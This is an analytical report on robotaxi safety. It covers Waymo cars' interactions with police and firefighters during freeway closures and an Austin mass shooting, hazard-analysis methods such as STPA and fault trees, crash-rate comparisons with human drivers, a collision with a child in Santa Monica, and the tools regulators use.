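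Safety drivers are still worth having even if they miss some errors. If the driver in this example catches nine errors in ten, the car has an uncorrected error every 500,000 miles instead of every 50,000. Even a tired driver who catches half of them doubles the distance between uncorrected errors. A safety driver also doesn't need a phone connection to intervene. Software with a known weakness should be tested with trained specialists behind the wheel. Kelety reported that Waymo kept testing this way on freeways elsewhere after California's freeway ban.

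The benefit of a human operator shrinks if the company takes more risks because one is present. Uber did this when it switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking and relied on the operator. Shorter shifts, a second person in the car and a camera that someone checks would help, but they raise the cost of each test mile, and no robotaxi company could pay for them across a commercial fleet.

### What a passenger can do

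Waymo's passengers can call the company's support staff or ask the car to pull over, but they may not drive. In May 2026, Elliot Slade was riding on Highway 101 in the San Francisco Bay Area when his Waymo drove through cones into a construction zone and sped up. A patrol car chased it, and Slade recalled officers shouting "Stop Waymo", according to Attack of the Fanboy's *San Francisco man says he feared for his life*. Both Slade and the officers knew what was wrong, but the car kept driving until it left the freeway.

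A request to pull over would have been poorly suited to this situation. The car chooses where to stop, which is fine for a passenger who feels sick. In a closed lane with workers nearby, the passenger needs the car to stop immediately, and the software that must find a safe stopping place may not have recognised that the car is in a closed lane.

Designers also can't count on the passenger being awake. Austin's emergency services recorded 99 calls about sleeping passengers in Waymo's first nine months in the city, according to Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*. When a passenger doesn't respond to a remote assistant's voice over the speakers, company rules often require a 911 call, and an ambulance crew may have to prepare for a heart attack.

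### Recognising an instruction

To follow an officer's hand signal, the software has to detect a person and infer that they are directing traffic from clues such as a uniform, a reflective vest or a position in the middle of a junction. It then estimates how the arms move over several frames, because a single frame may not distinguish "stop" from the middle of a wave. It must also work out which driver the gesture is meant for. Finally, the planner has to give the gesture priority over the traffic lights and the map.

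TÜV SÜD auditors reviewed Waymo's dealings with first responders and found that its cars could respond to traffic officers' gestures. But Tandon and colleagues note that it is unclear how well gesture recognition works in smoke or bad weather, or when an officer is partly hidden. Newer models that combine images with language use context better but still interpret pedestrians' gestures poorly.

Microphones can pick up an emergency vehicle's siren before the cameras see its lights, and the car usually responds by pulling over or stopping. Temporary closures are harder because they may consist of cones, a sign, a parked fire engine or only an officer's instructions. Road agencies can publish planned closures in the Work Zone Data Exchange, a standard digital format that the US Department of Transportation promotes. Coverage is patchy because each local agency has to take part, and nobody enters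 closures that a police officer has just improvised.

When a person directing traffic contradicts the traffic lights, a driverless car should follow the person. Lieutenant William White of the Austin police told city officials in April 2026 that driverless cars were "complying more with traffic signals than they are with the officers". The force had noticed the problem since July 2023, The Austin Chronicle reported. One plausible reason is that the car's map records exactly where each light is and what it governs, whereas the car always has to estimate what a gesture means. A planner that gives more weight to the more certain source will then follow the light, which is almost always right but is wrong when a police officer is directing traffic.

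### Interstate 280, 6 November 2026

California Highway Patrol officers were running a traffic break on northbound Interstate 280 near San Francisco so that crews could clear debris. In a traffic break, Hogan explains, patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes, and all traffic behind must stay behind them. Jalopnik's *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* adds that workers were standing on the freeway ahead.

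A passenger in another vehicle filmed a driverless Waymo trying to get past the patrol cars. Press descriptions of the video differ. Jalopnik says the Waymo tried to speed past in the left lane, while Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, says it edged towards an opening and hesitated. Rivers writes that it briefly drove onto the shoulder. They agree that officers closed the gap with their vehicles. The highway patrol confirmed that several officers did this and said the Waymo then stayed back with the other traffic.

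The highway patrol also said it had not communicated with Waymo about the incident, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*. Potter takes this to mean there was no contact before or after the incident. Nobody has published whether the car requested help from a remote agent or whether anyone was inside.

The officers had legal authority and could see the problem, but a phone call would have taken too long. If the car had got through and accelerated to 60 mph on the empty road, it would have reached any workers half a mile ahead in 30 seconds. Only physically blocking the car could work in that time. It did work, but officers had to put their own vehicles in front of a car whose next move they couldn't predict.

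Every part of the Waymo could have behaved as specified, although the public evidence doesn't establish this. The lanes were open on the map and there may have been no cones. The officers gave no hand signals and conveyed the instruction only by how they drove their patrol cars. A planner that treats those cars as slow, erratic vehicles could reasonably try to pass them. In that case, no part of the system was responsible for recognising a moving roadblock. Alternatively, Waymo may have required its software to recognise traffic breaks, which are common in California, and the software failed to do so.

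Waymo's recall filing offers some evidence of a recognition problem. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports that the filing lists eight cases between 1 October and 6 November in which cars entered closed freeway lanes, and states that the ADS had not correctly identified lanes closed by cones, patrol vehicles or construction vehicles. The I-280 car may be one of the eight. On 6 November Waymo narrowed the conditions for freeway driving, but three more cars entered a coned-off construction zone on 9 November, and Waymo added further restrictions over the next two days.

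An earlier incident on the same freeway went better because the car was stuck. The Almanac (2025) reported that when a grass fire closed I-280 on 30 August 2025, a Waymo tried to drive along the shoulder, then had to reverse out of the way of drivers who were using it to get back to an exit. An officer phoned Waymo, whose staff authorised him to take the wheel, and he drove the car the wrong way along the closed freeway to a car park. The newspaper quotes the highway patrol as saying that the car was never in autonomous mode during that drive. An ADS would rightly avoid such a manoeuvre in almost any other circumstances, which is a reason to let an officer drive rather than only give instructions.

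### One night in Austin

The first 911 call about the mass shooting in Austin on 1 March 2026 came at 1:58 a.m. About eight minutes later, a Waymo near the scene stopped across Nueces Street in front of an ambulance, which had to find another route.

Waymo said, according to CarPro, that its car met a blocked road, began a U-turn, encountered emergency vehicles and briefly yielded to them. Stopping is a reasonable way to yield at the kerb, but halfway through a U-turn it leaves the car sideways across the street. If Waymo's account is right, the U-turn and the yielding each worked correctly but together blocked the road. The courtesy features and the new prediction software combined in a similar way around school buses.

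Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) timed the rescue from a bystander's video. A police officer arrived about 30 seconds in and scanned a QR code on the car to reach Waymo's staff. Getting access took about another 30 seconds. He then took nearly a minute to disengage the ADS with Waymo's help and drive the car into a parking garage. City officials said the delay did not affect patient care, and The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the officer had followed the established procedure.

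A less well-known blockage a few streets away lasted longer. The fire department had set up a corridor for ambulances, but firefighters found four or five Waymos queued at Sixth and Guadalupe with ambulances stuck behind them. Firefighters and police tried to wave the cars south for several minutes, through several cycles of the traffic light. The cars moved only after someone contacted Waymo's remote assistance.

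The light must have turned green for the cars over several cycles, and they still didn't go, so obeying the light instead of the officers doesn't fully explain why they stayed put. Something else was holding them, perhaps the emergency vehicles nearby, a restriction on the area or the car in front. Outsiders can't tell which, because the account Waymo gave the city is confidential.

Firefighters have particular trouble with cars that move at the wrong moment. Battalion Chief Matt Holmes told the same April meeting that a Waymo had entered a fire scene in October 2025 and backed over a hose, which then filled with pressurised water, leaving the car stuck on it. A hose is a small object with no legal meaning on an ordinary street, but driving over one at a fire can cut off the water to a crew inside a building.

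In July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to driverless-car developers about a "clear pattern" of interference with first responders. It listed cars that drove into active scenes, blocked ambulances, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and cones. The agency calls this a functional insufficiency and rejects the idea that emergency scenes are rare edge cases. That seems right for a large city, where crews go out many times a day. But CNA's *Companies must address self-driving car interference with emergency vehicles, US says* points out that the letter identifies no specific incidents, so it can't be used to estimate how often interference happens. Austin's public dashboard held 248 reports of all kinds since 2023, none independently verified.

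### How fast the tools work

| Tool | What it depends on | Evidence on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Hand signals | The car recognising the gesture and the person's authority | Failed for several minutes at Sixth and Guadalupe |
| Patrol car used as a barrier | A vehicle in the right place | Stopped the I-280 car before it got past |
| Phone line or QR code | Somebody answering and checking who is calling | About 30 seconds to gain access on Nueces Street; reports of much longer waits |
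| Driving the car by hand | Access, then disengagement | Nearly a minute more on Nueces Street |
| Geofence | The company receiving the message and every car obeying it | Late and too small in Austin |

The Nueces Street case has the best timing record, but it is probably a favourable one, since the officer knew the procedure and had only one car to move. Developments Today's *First responders say progress is slipping* reports that just reaching the company has sometimes taken up to three minutes, and that a San Francisco operator once waited 53 minutes on Waymo's emergency line. This account is second-hand and doesn't give a typical wait. California's new rules require an answer within 30 seconds, according to Centrum.cz's *Samořídící auta porušují zákony a blokují záchranáře*.

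Moving cars by hand is also slow when there are several to move. At 90 seconds each, one officer would need seven and a half minutes to clear the five cars that were at Sixth and Guadalupe during a mass shooting.

A geofence is a boundary on the digital map that marks an area cars should stay out of, and it can redirect a whole fleet with one message. Austin expects companies to draw one with a radius of about 1,000 feet around a major scene. The one drawn on 1 March came late and was "significantly smaller", according to Roger Patterson, an ambulance service commander. Halving the radius leaves only a quarter of the area protected. A car at 25 mph covers 1,000 feet in 27 seconds, so cars can still reach the scene before a company clears the area, even if it meets the two-minute limit in California's rules. A geofence is also little use to a car that is already inside and hemmed in by ambulances.

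Training helps first responders use the manual tools faster, but some cities are better prepared than others. In March 2026, San Antonio's police and firefighters had received training and quick-reference guides, while Dallas was still working out its procedures. Holmes said Austin's fire department had offered to set up hoses, junctions and hand signals for Waymo to practise with, but the company had not yet accepted (FOX 7 Austin's *Austin first responders raise concerns about self-driving vehicles*). Such a drill would be inexpensive and would test the car as well as the crew, whereas teaching thousands of firefighters to scan QR codes gives more work to people who have little time for it.

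### When the wrong person takes control

Any override that works quickly for a police officer could also work for somebody pretending to be one. A thief could drive the car away, a stalker could trap a passenger, and a false geofence could send hundreds of cars out of a district.

Checking authority more strictly makes a car ignore more of the people who are really directing traffic. Suppose, as a constructed example, that of every 1,000 people a car detects waving near a junction, one is directing traffic. The software recognises 97 per cent of real traffic directors and wrongly flags 3 per cent of everyone else, so only about one flagged person in 32 is genuine. If the car also requires a uniform or vest, which the software detects on 95 per cent of the real ones and 2 per cent of the others, about 61 per cent of the people who pass are genuine. If it also requires a nearby emergency vehicle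 with its lights on, present for 80 per cent of the real ones and 1 per cent of the others, more than 99 per cent are genuine. But the car now ignores 26 per cent of real traffic directors, and an impostor with a vest and a flashing light still gets through. These figures assume that the clues are independent, which is not quite true.

The proof a car requires should depend on what the person is asking for. A car should stop for almost anybody who signals it to, because anyone can already stop a robotaxi by standing in front of it. The passenger needs a quick way to reach a remote agent in case the person outside means harm. Moving a few metres into clear space for a paramedic is nearly as safe as stopping. Going through a red light should require much stronger evidence, since a mistake could put the car in front of cross traffic. Handing over the steering wheel should require Waymo's staff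 to confirm who is asking. On Nueces Street, gaining access took about 30 seconds in all, which is tolerable for a stationary car.

Geofences need the strictest check because one false message affects many cars. They are also the easiest to protect because a city has only a few dispatch centres. Each centre can have its own digital credentials, so the company can verify a message automatically instead of questioning a caller. Restricting the size of each geofence and making it expire automatically would limit the harm if someone stole the credentials.

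None of the incidents described here involved an impostor. In Austin, real officers and firefighters stood in front of the cars and couldn't get them to move. So for now, it makes sense to accept a slightly higher risk of deception for the low-stakes instructions.

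## Finding and weighing system-level failures: hazard analysis, safety cases and crash statistics

Developers can look for system-level failures in the design before a car drives, and in the fleet's driving record afterwards. A hazard analysis can find dangers that have never hurt anyone, but it misses any that the analysts don't think of. Those appear in crash records only after they have caused a crash.

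### STPA on a single command

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that Leveson based on her argument that safety is a property of the whole system. The analyst treats the car and the people around it as controllers that give commands and receive feedback, then looks for commands that would be dangerous, whether or not any part has failed. A hypothetical example is the command "proceed past a stopped bus".

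The analyst first identifies the losses to prevent, here the death or injury of a child, and then the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to such a loss. The main hazard is the car moving past a bus while children may be crossing.

The analyst then draws the control structure. The planner commands the car to proceed or to stay. Perception supplies the state of the bus's lights and stop arm, the predictor estimates whether the car is in somebody's way, and a remote agent answers questions. The planner uses these inputs to form a process model, its current representation of the situation, such as "the signals are off".

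STPA supplies four prompts for finding unsafe control actions.

| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The planner gives it when it shouldn't | The car drives on while the stop arm is out |
| The planner withholds it when the car needs to move | The bus has left, and the car keeps an ambulance waiting |
| The planner gives it too early or too late | The lights go off, and the car sets off while a child is still crossing |
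| The planner continues it too long or stops it too soon | The car starts to pass, the stop arm comes out and the car carries on |

In the last step, the analyst works out how each unsafe action could come about. For the first row, the causal scenarios include these:

- The cameras catch the lights between flashes, so the planner believes they are off.
- The planner knows that the lights are on, but the predictor reports that the car is blocking the bus, and getting out of the way ranks higher.
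- The remote agent answers "No", and the planner gives up its own correct belief.
- The planner was right when it gave the command, but the bus driver puts the stop arm out a second later and nothing cancels the command.

None of these requires a broken part. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) explains that the last step of STPA is a causal analysis rather than a fault analysis because failures are not the only possible causes. The list of prompts in NHTSA's *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (2018) includes an incorrect process model and conflicting control actions as well as overheating and bad wiring.

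Each scenario leads to a requirement. For the second, it is the change of priority that Waymo made in its 2025 school-bus recall. For the third, the planner must weigh the agent's answer against what the car's sensors have detected.

### Fault trees and the ISO 21448 process

Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed fault tree analysis in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile. The analyst starts from one dangerous event and works down through "and" and "or" gates to basic events whose probabilities they can estimate.

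In an example with invented figures, a car can pass a bus whose signals are on for two reasons. Perception misses the signals once in 10,000 encounters. The car also asks an agent for help once in 100 encounters, and the agent answers wrongly once in 50 questions, which adds one failure in 5,000 encounters. The total is 3 in 10,000, and two-thirds of it comes from the agent. From this comparison, which STPA can't provide, the developer learns that a better screen for the agent would help more than a better camera.

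The method's weakness is that analysts usually choose failures as the basic events. They could add a branch in which the predictor misjudges the bus and the planner gives way to it, but nothing in the method prompts them to. Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the events are independent. If the glare that makes the car unsure also degrades the agent's picture, so that the agent is wrong one time in five, that branch becomes ten times as likely.

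Engineers who follow ISO 21448 start from what the function is meant to do and look for functional insufficiencies. For the bus, they might note that the courtesy rule makes no exception for school buses and that the predictor is sometimes wrong about a stationary one. They then look for triggering conditions, such as a bus that has stopped at an angle with traffic queuing behind it, and change the design or restrict where the car drives.

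The standard divides scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Engineers test the known hazardous ones directly and search for the unknown ones with broad road testing and simulation, until the remaining risk meets a criterion they set in advance. Unlike STPA, this gives the search a stopping point, though engineers keep watching for new hazardous scenarios after release. A strict criterion takes a lot of testing to confirm. For example, showing with 95 per cent confidence that a car wrongly passes at most one bus in a million takes about three million encounters with no wrongful passes.

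The methods work best together, and ISO 21448 includes STPA as one way to find insufficiencies. Engineers could use STPA to find the conflict over the bus, a fault tree to estimate how much it matters, and the ISO 21448 process to test whether the fix works.

### Does STPA find more?

The best numbers come from *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015), which divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group derived software safety requirements for a train door controller, an anti-lock brake and an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using a different technique for each. The techniques were STPA, fault trees, and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which works upwards from the ways each part could fail.

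| Technique | Share of all requirements reported | Share of requirement types covered | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

The difference in effectiveness was statistically significant, but the measure is weak. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first column "recall", which normally means the share of the right answers found. Here the three shares add up to 100 per cent, so they probably measure only each technique's share of all the requirements found. Nobody drew up an independent list of the right ones. A technique that leads people to write more requirements therefore scores higher, even if the extra ones don't matter.

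STPA also took longer, with an average close to the two-hour limit, and yielded only about 10 per cent more requirements per minute than FMEA. The comparison rests on nine lists written by groups of people with little experience of safety analysis. It is fair evidence that STPA leads beginners to write down more requirements, of more kinds, but not that experts using it would miss fewer fatal hazards.

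The other evidence comes mostly from case studies by people who favour the method. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) applied STPA to a fully automated vehicle project at the supplier Continental and judged it "effective and efficient". Leveson and colleagues compared STPA with the aviation industry's standard process on an aircraft wheel brake. According to Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, STPA identified hazards that the older process had omitted, especially those involving software, human factors and operations. This is plausible because STPA was designed to address those subjects, but Leveson invented the method she was testing.

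The four school bus scenarios above are obvious to anybody who has read the recall filing and the NTSB's account of the Austin event, but an analyst in the summer of 2025 would have had to pick them out of thousands. For lane centring, a far simpler job than driving a robotaxi, NHTSA examined 24 functions and listed several possible malfunctions for most of them. Waymo was familiar with STPA, and wrote in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) that it may be better than traditional techniques at spotting dangerous interactions. Outsiders don't know whether Waymo's analysts ever considered what the courtesy features would do at a school bus, or whether anyone repeated the analysis when the prediction software changed.

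### Safety cases

A hazard analysis produces a long list of requirements. A safety case has to persuade a reader that meeting those requirements makes the car acceptably safe. It consists of claims, evidence, and an argument connecting the evidence to the claims.

The main standard written for driverless vehicles is UL 4600, which the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020. Koopman led the drafting. The standard lists the topics that a safety case must address, from sensors to maintenance and the behaviour of other road users, and requires an independent assessment, but it does not set a driving test or a pass mark.

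Under UL 4600, developers also have to keep checking their claims against field data, using safety performance indicators, which attach a measurable threshold to a claim. For the claim that the car reliably stops for school buses, the threshold might be no more than one wrongful pass in 10,000 encounters. If the fleet exceeds that, the claim is false and the developer has to act, even if nobody has been hurt. Waymo's fleet meets thousands of school buses a week, so a serious deterioration would appear within weeks. The company did notice an increase in wrongful passes in October 2025, so it was evidently tracking something of this kind, though it hasn't published the threshold.

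Waymo says its safety case aims for the "absence of unreasonable risk". Before releasing a new configuration, the company breaks down the possible hazards, sets acceptance criteria, and assesses the claims and evidence. Outsiders can read this description but not the evidence for a particular release.

The standard objection to safety cases is that they can become mere paperwork. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people preparing it had treated it as a box-ticking exercise because they assumed the aircraft was safe anyway after 30 years of successful flying. Leveson has made the related criticism that people who must argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is.

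Both objections are good, but they apply only to a particular way of writing safety cases. An assessor can reward reviewers for finding flaws in the argument, and field data can refute a claim, however well written it is. The Nimrod review is also a warning against relying on a good safety record.

### Monitors and simulation

A run-time monitor is separate software that watches the ADS while it drives and intervenes when it detects that the car has broken a rule. Some researchers derive the rules from an STPA, and *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) cites such work. For the bus, the rule might be that a car that detects active signals must stay stopped until it detects that they have gone off. A monitor with that rule could have stopped the cars in the 2025 recall, regardless of the planner's ranking.

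It could not help a car that never detected the signals. A monitor that uses the same perception software as the car is subject to the same errors. For instance, a collision check on the planned path might have allowed the Cruise car's pull-over, because the software had lost track of the woman underneath. A monitor that checks whether the car is inside its ODD will miss a road closure that isn't on the map.

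Giving the monitor its own sensors helps, but causes more false alarms. Waymo's fleet drives about 4 million miles a week, so a monitor that stopped a car needlessly once every 10,000 miles would cause about 400 such stops a week, each with some risk of a rear-end collision.

Simulation lets engineers try dangerous scenes without endangering anyone. In the simplest form, they replay a recorded drive with new software. The other road users follow their recorded paths, so if the new software brakes earlier, the car behind may pass straight through the simulated car. Engineers can replace the recorded road users with models that react, but the result depends on how well those models imitate people. A simulator that gives the planner a perfect list of objects doesn't test perception.

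The choice of scenes matters just as much. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its own software in each driver's place. Waymo reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging for crashes caused by human mistakes, but a collection of such crashes is unlikely to include a car that drives on because its software determines that it is blocking a school bus.

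### Waymo's crash record

Waymo is the only robotaxi company that publishes enough mileage for outsiders to calculate a crash rate. The most recent peer-reviewed study it cites on its safety page is Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. The study found that Waymo's cars had significantly lower rates than human drivers of crashes involving any injury, a suspected serious injury or an airbag deployment. Waymo updates its own figures more often, using similar methods.

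The main independent study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports that companies must file with NHTSA and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They compared these with police records of human drivers' crashes. The study is a preprint, and its mileage figures still come from Waymo.

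| Source | Driverless miles | Human drivers in the comparison | Crash rate, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million, to January 2025 | Same areas, surface streets | Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections: 96% lower (87–99%) |
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Same areas, surface streets, weighted to where Waymo drives | Serious injury or death: 95% lower (85–99%); any injury: 82% lower (79–85%); any airbag: 82% lower (77–85%) |
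| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million, July 2021 to December 2024 | Same urban areas, without freeways | Police-reportable crashes: 68% lower (60–75%) |

The intervals in Waymo's row follow from its crash counts (about 3, 183 and 80) if we treat the human rates as exact. They account only for chance, which is a smaller source of uncertainty than whether the comparison is fair.

Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that drivers don't report. Without that adjustment, Waymo's own rate would still be about 74 per cent lower than the human rate. The choice of area has a bigger effect. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, about five times the 1.27 that Teoh and colleagues found. Waymo's figure gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive, while Teoh's covers the whole urban area.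 Waymo's approach is more sensible for comparing its cars with human drivers.

In Teoh's study, Waymo's overall crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable. There is too little data to draw a conclusion for some groups. Waymo's cars had one police-reportable crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists, and the cyclist rate could be anything from 62 per cent lower than the human rate to almost four times as high.

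*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint on the same federal reports, identifies two problems that make driverless cars look better. Many of the cars are empty, so fewer people are there to get hurt. When Jang counted only occupied cars, the difference between the shares of driverless and human crashes that caused an injury shrank by about 42 per cent. The companies also write the crash descriptions, which often omit important facts. Jang used a language model to judge from these descriptions whether crashes were reportable. In 46 per cent of the crashes where the data named a police agency, the model judged the crash unreportable and the description did not mention the police.

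Neither problem seems large enough to reverse the result. Airbags go off even in an empty car, and Waymo's airbag deployment rate is as far below the human one as its injury rate is. Using the crash descriptions, Teoh and colleagues judged 308 of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes unreportable. About 139 of those judgements, or 45 per cent, would have to be wrong for Waymo's rate to match the human one. Across all companies, they noted police involvement in 16 per cent of the crashes they judged unreportable. If Waymo's share was the same and all of those judgements were wrong, its rate would still be about 44 per cent below the human one.

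A driverless car can have a better record than the average human and still be unsafe, because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, as Teoh and colleagues point out. An insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo used a harder benchmark of only newer cars with modern driver assistance, though some of those cars were also driven badly. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 86 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 90 per cent fewer injury claims than this benchmark.

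### No fatal crashes in 50 million miles

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in the reports for 2021 to 2024, but the mileage was too low to show that Waymo's cars kill fewer people. If fatal crashes happen independently at a rate of r per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is e^(−rn), which falls to 5 per cent when rn is about 3 (the natural logarithm of 20). So after n miles with no fatal crash, one can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

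For 50 million miles, the bound is 6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, compared with a rate of about 2.2 for human drivers in the study. A fleet as deadly as those drivers would average about 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles and would have a one-in-three chance of having none. The bound falls to the human rate after about 136 million miles without a fatal crash. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result.

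The rule also assumes that the rate stays constant, which is doubtful when the software keeps changing. A release that runs for four weeks covers about 16 million miles. Even with no fatal crash, that only shows that the rate is below 19 per 100 million miles, an upper limit more than eight times the human rate.

### What an average can hide

Waymo combines all its software releases in one figure because splitting the miles by release would leave too few crashes in each group. Researchers have long done the same with features like automatic emergency braking. But a bad release can go unnoticed in the combined figure. If a new release doubled the rate of injury crashes for two weeks and 8 million miles before Waymo withdrew it, it would add about five crashes to the existing 183. The published reduction would fall from 82.1 to 81.6 per cent.

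Failures in rare situations are even harder to see in crash rates. A car could wrongly pass every school bus that was showing its signals and still have an excellent crash rate, because these encounters make up a tiny part of its driving. The number of wrongful passes per encounter would reveal the problem, but nobody publishes it.

Many unsafe acts also cause no crash. None of the 20 illegal passes that Austin's school district counted in the autumn of 2025 led to a reported collision. By the rule of three, this shows only that the chance of hitting a child is below about 15 per cent per pass, so the risk could still be very high.

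The California freeway ban is another example. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reported that the DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard", although Waymo said that the construction-zone incidents on Highway 101 had involved no injuries or collisions. The newspaper's analysis found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. The DMV's judgment is compatible with the falling crash rate because the figures in the table exclude freeways, and crash rates don't count cars that enter a work zone without hitting anything.

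### Santa Monica, 23 January 2026

The collision with a child in Santa Monica shows that one event can support opposite conclusions. At about 8:30 a.m., a Waymo car dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school and turned, empty, onto 24th Street. Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reports that a nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and ran across the road in front of it, from behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph. It braked, hit her with its front right corner and stopped almost immediately. She reported minor injuries.

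Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to less than 6 mph before contact. It added that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph, so the difference greatly affects how badly a child is likely to be hurt.

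Waymo gave no inputs for this calculation, but the claim is plausible. With equally hard braking, at 7 m/s² for instance, starting to brake about three-tenths of a second earlier accounts for the difference between 14 and 6 mph. A computer that monitors the road continuously could easily react that much sooner.

However, the human driver in the model apparently starts at the same speed as the car. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) instead examines whether the car showed appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time, with children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. An attentive parent who saw those conditions might have been driving more slowly before the girl appeared.

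If the Waymo car had started at 15.9 mph instead of 17, it would have stopped in the distance it took to slow to 6 mph, assuming the same constant braking. Such braking takes the same amount off the square of a car's speed over a given distance, whatever its initial speed. The Waymo car lost 17² − 6² = 253, and √253 is about 15.9. The result doesn't depend on how hard the car braked, and a slower car would have had some room to spare, because it covers less ground before its brakes take hold.

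The collision happened in a 25 mph school zone, so Waymo's car was well below the limit. But a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. At 15 mph, with the same reaction and braking, the car would have stopped before reaching her. If it had obeyed the lower limit, it was probably accelerating as it left the zone, beside a queue of cars from which children were likely to emerge.

The car may therefore have responded to the girl better than a person could and still have been going slightly too fast for the place, so Waymo's account and the investigators' concern can both be right. Whether this was a system-level failure depends on the speed Waymo required the planner to choose near a school, which neither agency has reported. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* noted that, according to federal records, this was the second time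 a Waymo car had made contact with a child. In Waymo's statistics, a collision like this counts as one injury crash with a pedestrian, however carefully the car was driving, and the human benchmark doesn't distinguish between careful and careless drivers either.

### The case for keeping the cars on the road

The strongest reply to these reservations is that crash statistics already include the harm from system-level failures. Injuries caused by lost tracks, conflicting rules or bad fallbacks count toward the total, which is still far below the total for human drivers. Waymo estimates that it prevents about one serious-injury crash every eight days. The people spared include pedestrians and other drivers who never chose to ride in a robotaxi.

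On this view, the public judges driverless cars by the wrong standard. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road safety officials, said people expect the cars "to be flawless while quietly accepting a human driving record" with its many deaths (GHSA, *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*). Waymo also cites RAND modelling, which found that deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones.

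Robotaxis may add traffic, partly because they drive around empty, and Teoh and colleagues warn that this could reduce or even reverse their safety benefit. On Waymo's figures, its cars could drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced before the number of injury crashes rose. Even if the true advantage is half as large, the extra traffic is unlikely to cancel it.

The argument against taking the whole fleet off the road is strong. In the school-bus case, 56 days passed between the first known event and the last software update. At Waymo's current mileage, its cars would drive about 32 million miles in that time. Waymo's figures imply that human drivers would have about six more crashes with serious injuries over the same distance, while the school-bus violations had hurt nobody so far.

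The argument is much weaker against a narrow restriction. Suppose Waymo had only kept its cars away from school-bus routes at pick-up and drop-off times, and this had cut its mileage by 5 per cent. The same calculation gives about 0.3 extra serious crashes, while the restriction would have removed nearly all the risk its cars pose to children boarding buses. No figures yet support the argument for freeways, because Waymo says it has driven too few miles there to make a comparison.

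## What regulators do after incidents

After an incident, regulators can get a company to fix the unsafe behaviour, keep its cars away from places where it is dangerous, or examine how the company came to release the software. American law makes it much easier for regulators to get one behaviour fixed than to examine the process that produced it.

### What each instrument can reach

| Instrument | Who uses it | What prompts it | What it reaches |
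|---|---|---|---|
| Crash reporting order | NHTSA | A crash | The facts of one crash, as the company reports them |
| Defect investigation | NHTSA | Signs of a safety defect | One behaviour, with power to demand tests and design records |
| Recall | The manufacturer, overseen by NHTSA | The manufacturer decides there is a defect | One behaviour |
| Recall query | NHTSA | Signs that a remedy hasn't worked | The remedy, and why it fell short |
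| Safety recommendation | NTSB | An investigation | Anything, including management and regulators, but nobody has to comply |
| Permit limit or suspension | California DMV | A risk to the public, or false information | Where the cars drive, or whether they drive at all |

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes that involve an ADS, the most serious within five days. Waymo told the agency about the collision with a child in Santa Monica on the day it happened and filed the required report five days later, according to NHTSA's *PE26001 Open Resume*. But companies don't have to report a car that drives past a loading school bus, or between road workers, without hitting anything. The order therefore wouldn't have covered the events behind Waymo's school-bus recall or its November recall over closed freeway lanes, because none of them involved a collision.

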